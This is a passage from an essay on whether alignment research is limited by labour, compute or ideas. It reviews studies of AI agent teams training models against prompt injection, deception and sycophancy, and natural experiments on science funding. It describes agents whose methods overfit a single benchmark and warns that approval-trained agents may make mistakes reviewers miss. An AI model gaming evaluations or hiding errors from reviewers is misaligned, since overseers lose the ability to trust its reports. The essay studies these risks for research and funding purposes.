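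The audits also suggest that much of the late search was wasted. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test methods from different places in the ranking for two kinds of failure. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in data it processes, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7.

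The top-ranked methods therefore scored higher on the benchmark than those in the middle of the ranking, but were hardly any safer in the audit. Chen and colleagues are cautious about this result because they audited only four methods for each failure, and slow improvement would be hard to detect.

### A week of search on larger models

Two longer runs show diminishing returns more directly. In each, twelve agents spent seven days trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a larger open model. Each agent had eight H100 chips. Petri scored the results, with a maximum of 100 for a model that showed none of the behaviours.

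On GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted score was 11.2 after two hours, 17.1 after a day and 21.6 at the end. The final score was 26% higher than the first day's and took seven times as much search, which gives an elasticity of about 0.12 for agents and chips together. None of the last 41 submissions improved on the best score.

Qwen2.5-72B improved faster, from 4.2 after two hours to 20.2 after a day and 38.7 about halfway through the week. The agents then made 112 more submissions over another 80 hours without beating that score. An estimate of the return to added effort would therefore be high if it used only the first half of the week and zero if it used only the second.

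The plateau also depended on what the researchers counted as progress. They rejected any method that made a model significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests. One rejected submission for GLM-4-32B scored 48.0, compared with the winner's 21.6, and did better than the winner on nine of the ten behaviours. The search slowed down at 21.6 under this rule, but someone who cared only about preventing harm, and not about keeping the model useful, could say that it had much further to go.

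### Whether different ideas help

The two Anthropic studies differ on the value of variety. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to different examples. A second team of nine, given no directions, quickly settled on a few similar approaches and reached a PGR of just under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. The team with directions reached 0.97.

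A person could write nine vague suggestions in an afternoon, so the return to that human input looks very large. The result also fits the idea that people and agents are complements. However, there was only one team of each kind, and nobody knows how much two identical teams would have differed.

Chen and colleagues ran a better-replicated test on jailbreaks, with seven runs for each kind of team. They compared teams with no human idea, teams in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and teams in which each agent started from a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

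The team measured variety by sorting the agents' methods into eight families and calculating the entropy of the mix. Entropy is 0 bits if every recent method belongs to one family and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. Agent teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, as varied as an even mix of about four families, and teams sharing one idea started at 1.5 bits. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the agent teams were near 0.4 bits, which means they were mostly trying versions of one approach.

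The August test therefore shows that a varied start did not help, but it does not show whether the agents would have done better if they had stayed varied. In the April study, the directions did keep the agents exploring different approaches. Those directions were also vague, which left the agents more freedom than the complete methods used in August. Wen and colleagues had found during development that giving agents specific ideas in advance, written by Claude, worked much worse than giving them vague directions.

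Differences between the problems may also explain part of the disagreement. For weak-to-strong supervision, most published methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap, so a team that settled early on a familiar approach could miss a much better one. For many of the ten failures, the literature already contained an approach that worked, so there was less to gain from exploring widely. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique.

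Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. In two further runs, the agents could test only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the final benchmark score was higher than in the ordinary run, but the Petri result was worse. On power seeking, the benchmark score was about the same and the Petri result was much better.

### Removing the forum, the reading or an idea

Chen and colleagues also reran the sycophancy experiment with parts of the setup removed. After 150 methods, the full setup had closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for a team without the shared forum. If that difference is real, agents are more productive when they can read each other's results, contrary to what Soares reports about human research leaders.

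A team with neither internet access nor a literature review closed 20.7%, compared with 29.4% for a team with a review but no internet access. However, each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these differences between setups. The team with a review but no internet access also beat the full setup by six points, which is hard to explain except as luck. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the value of the forum or the review.

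A different set of restrictions provides more evidence about ideas. The researchers limited the kinds of training the agents could use on sycophancy but did not change the compute for each method.

| Training the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Imitating example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitation plus self-distillation, with any permitted data | 18.7% |
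| Anything allowed in the main experiment | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training a model to match the probabilities that a reference version of itself assigns to each next word. Allowing this technique roughly quadrupled the best result. Without it, the agents in the top row finished last even though they proposed more methods than any other team.

This comes close to testing the effect of a new idea while labour and compute stay about the same. An observer who saw only the agents in the top row would have correctly concluded that the problem was limited by ideas. In the main experiment, the technique was already in the literature, so more search worked well on the same problem.

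Each row is again a single run, on one failure and one small model, and the team did not test these methods on the unseen benchmark. The difference between 4.5% and 6.0% could easily be noise. The jump to 18.7% is less likely to be noise, because 84% of the accepted methods in that run, including the winner, used the new technique.

Limited compute can also make researchers miss good ideas. Few agents used reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good outputs, because it did not fit into 30 minutes on one chip. Wen and colleagues found that it mostly failed on their small models but thought it might work on larger ones. A team with more chips could run more small experiments or try larger ones, and the returns to these two uses might be very different. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI companies also differ between these two cases.

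### From small models to a frontier one

In both studies, most of the work involved models far weaker than the agents. But Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but could not invent new training methods.

It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% of the gap.

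That figure is hard to rely on for three reasons. The agent chose its solution by its score on this one audit, while production alignment training must address many behaviours that the audit did not cover. The early version had already received some alignment-related training. The team also did not check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Still, the result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, and it suggests that agents can do some useful alignment work on models that companies sell. It does not show whether more agents would have closed the remaining seven-point gap. Anthropic sells the models that did the work in both studies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

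### Whether the bottleneck moves to evaluation

For problems with an automatic score, Chen and colleagues' experiments support Wen and colleagues' view that the bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations. In one experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, giving each team a different benchmark. The agents trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

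Hundreds of extra experiments therefore achieved almost nothing when the evaluation was too narrow. With several benchmarks, the same kind of search produced methods that worked on unseen tests. To choose those benchmarks, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark. An agenda can therefore have too few people to design evaluations even when it has more than enough agents to run experiments.

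For now, checking the agents' work seems manageable. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. They expect checking to become harder if agents keep optimising for results alone and the agents' methods become less familiar.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, an ICML 2026 position paper, argues that a lack of institutional capacity holds back alignment research. It criticises the assumption that the main limit is how capable AI models are, and that research will therefore speed up as they improve. Based on that assumption, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

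The two views are partly compatible, since designing good evaluations is part of what an institution needs to be able to do, but they suggest different investments. A funder could hire people to build better tests if evaluation design is the bottleneck, but if institutions are the bottleneck, those tests might make little difference until organisations can act on them.

Anthropic's studies cannot settle this because most institutional barriers were consistently low. The company supported the work, and chips, models and scoring systems were already available. A similar experiment at organisations with different levels of access and support would be more informative.

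### Research without a reliable score

Both studies used problems that suit agents, as their authors acknowledge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results may not extend to the rest of alignment. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

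One such task is deciding what an experiment on a safe, weak model implies about a dangerous, strong one. Another is combining many results into an overall estimate of whether a model is safe. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Adding agents would then increase the number of convincing papers, but not necessarily the number of correct ones.

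Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* studies are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaged together, they are worth only this many independent studies:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred studies provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as just under ten. Human researchers share biases too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the correlation to be higher among agents with the same weights and training data. An agenda that needs independent evidence may therefore gain less from a thousand copies of one agent than from a few more people or from agents built on different models.

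Their paper makes an argument and does not measure the correlation. Later experiments have often corrected mistakes in science, and AI agents could speed that up. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

Agents' abilities are also changing quickly, which makes older estimates of their returns unreliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks how coding agents are affecting the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also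 varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures cover AI research in general, and finishing a task does not necessarily advance a research agenda. But they show why agent-hours are an inconsistent measure of labour. In an hour, an agent in October could do work that agents usually failed at in March, so a study comparing the two months would have to adjust for agent quality before attributing any gain to the number of agents.

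## Natural experiments in other sciences and designs alignment funders could copy

Economists who study science can rarely assign money or researchers at random, so they look for cases where grants were awarded almost by chance, or where researchers moved for reasons unrelated to the state of their field. These natural experiments avoid the identification problem because one input changes while the others stay much the same. Many use records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of research in the world.

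### Applicants near the funding line

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all training and standard grant applications to NIH from 1980 to 2000. NIH funds applications in order of their reviewers' scores until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff have almost the same score, so any later difference in their output should come mainly from the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. The study found that a grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years.

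Many rejected applicants probably found money elsewhere, so comparing them with grant recipients measures what an NIH grant adds to a scientist's next best option. Jacob and Lefgren think this low return therefore understates the effect of funding.

Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues, in *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found a more encouraging result for academic chemistry from 1990 to 2009. Funding had a strong positive effect on the number of articles, and the effect was similar in size across different groups of universities. They point out that earlier studies used different units of measurement, which may explain part of the contrast, since a rejected scientist can get money from another source but a whole field cannot make up for a cut so easily.

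New Zealand's Marsden Fund had a modest effect too. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) compared grant winners with unsuccessful applicants, adjusting for the review panels' evaluations. Winners published 3–5% more a year, or 5–8% more when weighted by citations, for five years after the grant. Among proposals that reached the second round, the evaluations did not predict which would succeed.

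### Windfalls for whole research areas

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used the same funding line to study research areas. NIH committees rank applications within a scientific specialty. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a disease or part of the body, then funds applications from many committees in order of those ranks. One specialty can therefore have more applications funded by the cancer institute than another, even when both send equally good ones.

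The team took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's funding cutoff and assumed that, by chance, half of each area's applications in that window would be funded. They treated any funding above or below that level as a windfall, positive or negative. Windfalls in one year did not predict an area's funding in the years before or after, as they would have if NIH had been favouring promising areas.

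Across 14,085 combinations of disease, specialty and year, an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants of average size. The elasticity was 0.44, compared with 0.59 in an ordinary regression with the same controls, so correcting for NIH's choices of what to fund lowered the estimate by about a quarter. Even with a sample this large, the corrected estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 5.3 patents.

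Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. An alignment funder who judged an interpretability grant only by interpretability results could miss a similar share of its benefits.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress produced a much bigger funding shock when it roughly doubled NIH's annual budget between 1998 and 2003. But the money reached every disease over the same few years, so no part of NIH was left unaffected for comparison. Azoulay and colleagues' estimate makes little use of the doubling because their controls remove changes that affect all the specialties working on a disease in the same year.

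Rosenbloom and colleagues found that chemists' output accelerated rapidly in the late 1990s and early 2000s relative to the money and people devoted to chemistry. If biomedical research had a similar acceleration, anyone who simply compared its output before and after the NIH budget grew would mistakenly attribute the acceleration to the larger budget.

An elasticity of 0.44 implies that doubling the money would produce 36% more patents. Relying on that figure would be risky, because a windfall goes to scientists who have already applied, while a sustained doubling leads universities to build laboratories and train people who will later need grants. Coefficient Giving's planned increase for 2026 is more like a sustained doubling than a windfall.

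### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funders can also add labour to an agenda by paying scientists to switch to it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates the cost of doing this from NIH's requests for applications, which offer money for research on a topic NIH has chosen. Myers examined how scientists' likelihood of applying varied with the size of the offer and the topic's similarity to their earlier work.

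Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile. In the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers called one standard deviation a qualitatively small difference, but found that getting a scientist to switch by that much took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. According to the published paper, targeted grants also seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost.

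If alignment works the same way, a call for interpretability proposals will mostly attract people who already work on something close to it. Counting all of them as new labour would overstate how much labour the call added, much as relabelling inflates the count of safety papers.

### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

The collapse of the Soviet Union is a rare case of researchers arriving without a matching increase in money. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised in different fields from Americans. They published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics.

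Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, tracked 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States and 29,392 American mathematicians. The newcomers averaged 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. Borjas and Doran tested whether Americans in fields in which Soviet mathematicians specialized fared differently after 1992 from Americans in fields in which the newcomers did little work.

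Americans whose work was closer to the Soviet mix of fields published less. By one measure, an American whose work matched that mix perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. Over 17 years, the difference adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. Actual losses were smaller because nobody matched perfectly. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63.

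The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of university jobs and for the limited attention of other mathematicians. The newcomers' students did better than classmates with other advisers, but this gain was smaller than the loss to students of Americans in Soviet-style fields.

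Taken literally, these results put the elasticity for researchers close to zero, even for excellent recruits. However, paper counts may be a poor measure here. If journals publish a fixed number of pages, the number of papers can stay flat while the mathematics in them improves.

### Slower turnover in large fields

A field's growth may also make it harder for new ideas to catch on. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. It counts a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on.

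| Papers in the field that year | Share of new papers that are disruptive | Correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 27% | – |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.74 |

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers rely on famous papers, and that when many new ideas appear at once, none of them spreads. If so, adding researchers could make an agenda more idea-limited, because the insight it needs would be harder to notice.

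This evidence is observational. In their supplementary information, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that fields settle on a fruitful set of ideas as they age and grow as a result. They found an effect of size beyond that of time, but cannot rule out other causes. Physics Today's *its all too much* also raises the possibility that averaging over a subject as broad as applied physics creates spurious correlations.

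Interpretability, with 657 preprints in 2025, is still at the small end of this range. AI safety as a whole, with 3,813, is already past the first row. But if alignment researchers compete for attention with everyone in machine learning, the relevant field is far larger than either.

### What carries over to a small, young field

Reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to alignment funding. In New Zealand, the panels' evaluations did not predict success in the second round, and at NIH, a grant's rank near the funding cutoff did not predict its publications or patents. Committees at the NeurIPS conference had the same difficulty with machine-learning papers. A funder therefore loses little by choosing at random among strong applicants.

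Myers's switching costs probably apply to a professor who has spent 20 years on computer vision. They matter less for new graduates who enter through mentorship programmes, because they have little expertise to abandon.

The Soviet result depends on how scarce jobs and attention are. New alignment organisations have been opening quickly, and a preprint does not take up anyone else's journal pages. But within a company that caps its headcount, a new hire takes someone else's place. The Soviet mathematicians also arrived fully trained, so their case doesn't show how much time it takes to supervise beginners.

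The elasticities themselves apply poorly to alignment research because they describe patents and papers in mature fields with many alternative funders. More importantly, none of these studies isolates the effect of compute or a similar input, so they cannot show whether an agenda needs compute more than people.

### Three designs for one agenda

An alignment funder could get more relevant evidence by running its own tests. The table lists three designs for interpretability that would also work for scalable oversight.

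| | Compute lottery | Admission cut-off | Factorial experiment with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A fixed amount of compute for experiments | A place on a research programme | Twice the agents, twice the compute per agent, or a supplied idea |
| Outcome fixed in advance | Blind ratings of each applicant's best work after 18 months | The same ratings, 18 months after the admission decision | Final score on a test the agents never see |
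| Counts against labour-limited | Winners do much better with no extra staff | Admitted applicants do no better, although most of those rejected left research | Extra agents add little when total compute stays fixed |
| Counts against compute-limited | Winners used much more compute but do no better | Admitted applicants do much better with no more compute than those rejected | Extra compute per agent adds little |
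| Counts against idea-limited | Winners do much better without a new insight | Admitted applicants do much better in quality, not just in number of papers | A supplied idea adds little |

The funder should also decide beforehand what counts as "little", for example a 95% interval entirely below 0.2 standard deviations, because a nonsignificant difference in a small study does not show that the difference is small.

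For the first two designs, the ratings should come from two panels, one of pragmatists and one of defenders of the ambitious programme. If both panels see a gain, the result will be hard to dismiss. If only one does, the panels disagree about what counts as progress, and a larger sample won't resolve that.

**The compute lottery.** Reviewers reject applications below a quality bar, and the funder draws the winners from the rest. The rules have to say whether winners may use the compute to run AI researchers, which would count as labour. Losers may find chips elsewhere, as rejected NIH applicants found money, so the funder should record how much compute everyone used and calculate

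return to compute = (winners' output − losers' output) ÷ (winners' compute − losers' compute)

If winners use 10,000 chip-hours and losers find 4,000 of their own, the winners' gain comes from 6,000 extra hours. Giving a third group a research engineer who costs as much as the compute would allow a comparison between people and chips.

**The admission cut-off.** MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so there would be no shortage of people just below the line. The analysis fits

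output = α + τ × admitted + β × score + error

where *admitted* is 1 or 0 and τ is the jump at the line. Where mentors pick their own fellows there is no single line, but an analyst could pool many small ones, as Azoulay and colleagues pooled the lines of 17 NIH institutes. Each MATS place also includes a compute budget. To separate the two, the programme could offer the same compute to a random half of the applicants just below the line.

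This design measures the gain only for marginal fellows, not for the best ones, but an expanding programme mostly adds marginal fellows.

The factorial experiment has eight kinds of team, because each of its three treatments has two levels. In the formula progress = *A* × *L*^*a* × *C*^*b*, *L* is the number of agents and *C* is total compute. Doubling the agents while keeping compute per agent fixed also doubles total compute, so it multiplies progress by 2^(*a*+*b*). Doubling compute per agent multiplies progress by 2^*b*. If doubling the agents raises progress by 50% and doubling compute per agent raises it by 20%, then *a* + *b* is 0.58 and *b* is 0.26, so *a* is 0.32.

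The supplied ideas should be techniques published after the agents' training data ended, and the agents should have no internet access. Teams without an idea should get an unhelpful document of similar length. The experiment also needs several ideas, because a single one might be unusually good or bad.

Chen and colleagues have already run the part of this design that concerns ideas, but not the part that varies agents and compute independently.

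A survey experiment would be much cheaper than any of these. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen attributes would change their research strategy. An alignment funder could randomly vary the staff and compute in a hypothetical grant to learn which input researchers think they lack. Myers and Tham found that longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks, so offering long grants to recent graduates may not produce bolder ideas.

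### How many people a test needs

Suppose a funder wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Difference to detect (*d*) | People per group | Both groups | Cohorts of 60 |
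|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 348 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 52 |

A difference of 0.5 standard deviations would move a researcher from the middle of the field to about the 69th percentile, which is a lot to expect from one grant. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, $10 million was about a quarter of an average area's funding and produced 2.7 patents, an effect of only 0.1 standard deviations. A first research job may change a newcomer's output by more than that, but a funder should not count on 0.5.

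MATS cohorts had about 60 fellows in 2023 and 120 in summer 2026. Splitting 60 people into two groups of 30 would reliably detect only differences of at least 0.72 standard deviations. Comparing 60 fellows with 60 rejected applicants lowers that minimum to 0.51, and comparing them with 240 lowers it to 0.40. With only 60 fellows, the minimum can't fall below 0.36, however many rejected applicants are included. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take several cohorts, all with the same outcome measure.

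A lottery the size of The Alignment Project's shortlist, with 60 winners and 41 losers, would detect a difference of about 0.57.

The cut-off design needs more people than a lottery because admission depends closely on the score. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the line, their correlation with admission is 0.87. By the 1 − ρ² rule that Erdil and colleagues applied to US productivity data, the design needs four times as many people as a lottery, or about 250 per group to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If scores near the line do not predict outcomes, as at NIH, the analyst can leave the score out of the analysis and need only 63 per group, but should make that choice before seeing the results.

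Agent experiments use runs more efficiently, since every run helps estimate all three effects. With 128 runs, 16 for each kind of team, each estimate compares 64 runs with the other 64. At $18,000 per run, which is what Wen and colleagues spent on their nine agents, the experiment would cost about $2.3 million, though runs with larger teams would cost more. If the effects are large compared with the noise between runs, say 1.5 standard deviations, 16 runs in total might be enough, for roughly $290,000.

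Agents and compute are complements if extra agents help more when compute is plentiful. Testing this means detecting a difference between two effects, which takes four times as many runs as detecting a single effect of the same size.

### Skewed output

These calculations work best when outcomes follow something like a bell curve, and research output does not. American mathematicians published a mean of 6.8 papers each from 1992 to 2008, but the median was 1 and the maximum was 768. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, citations to individual articles follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve.

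Suppose output is log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in its natural logarithm. The mean is then about three times the median. If a grant raised everyone's output by 50%, a study would need about 870 people per group to detect the effect by comparing average output, or about 215 by comparing average log output.

Logarithms do not work for people who produced nothing, although ranking everyone avoids that problem. They also give little weight to the very top, and a funder may care mainly about the one fellow in a hundred who starts a new research agenda. No affordable trial would measure the effect on such rare successes. Blind ratings on a fixed scale also give little weight to the very top, since an extraordinary paper and an excellent one may both get full marks.

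### Spillovers between the groups

A comparison between winners and losers also assumes that the treatment does not affect the losers. It often will, because researchers share code and results. Suppose a compute lottery has as many winners as losers, each winner produces 10 more units of progress, and the tools the winners release help each loser produce 4 more. The comparison would show a gain of 6 per grant, although each grant added 14 in total.

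Competition has the opposite effect. If each winner's output rises by 10 units because they get a job that a loser would otherwise have had, and the loser's output falls by 10, the comparison shows a gain of 20 although the field has gained nothing. Borjas and Doran's finding suggests this is a real danger where jobs are scarce.

Tracking citations from funded work would capture only part of its benefit to others. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms and found that citations would miss about half of these spillovers.

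A funder can reduce spillovers by assigning compute to whole research groups, so that close colleagues all receive it or all go without. But colleagues' results resemble each other, so each extra person in a group adds less information. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 113 people, or 23 groups, on each side. Finding 46 comparable groups in one alignment agenda would be difficult. McAleese's 2025 list, for example, has only ten organisations labelled as interpretability groups.

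Experimenters can avoid this problem by using teams of AI agents and keeping them apart. But the results then exclude any gains to an agenda from teams reading each other's work.
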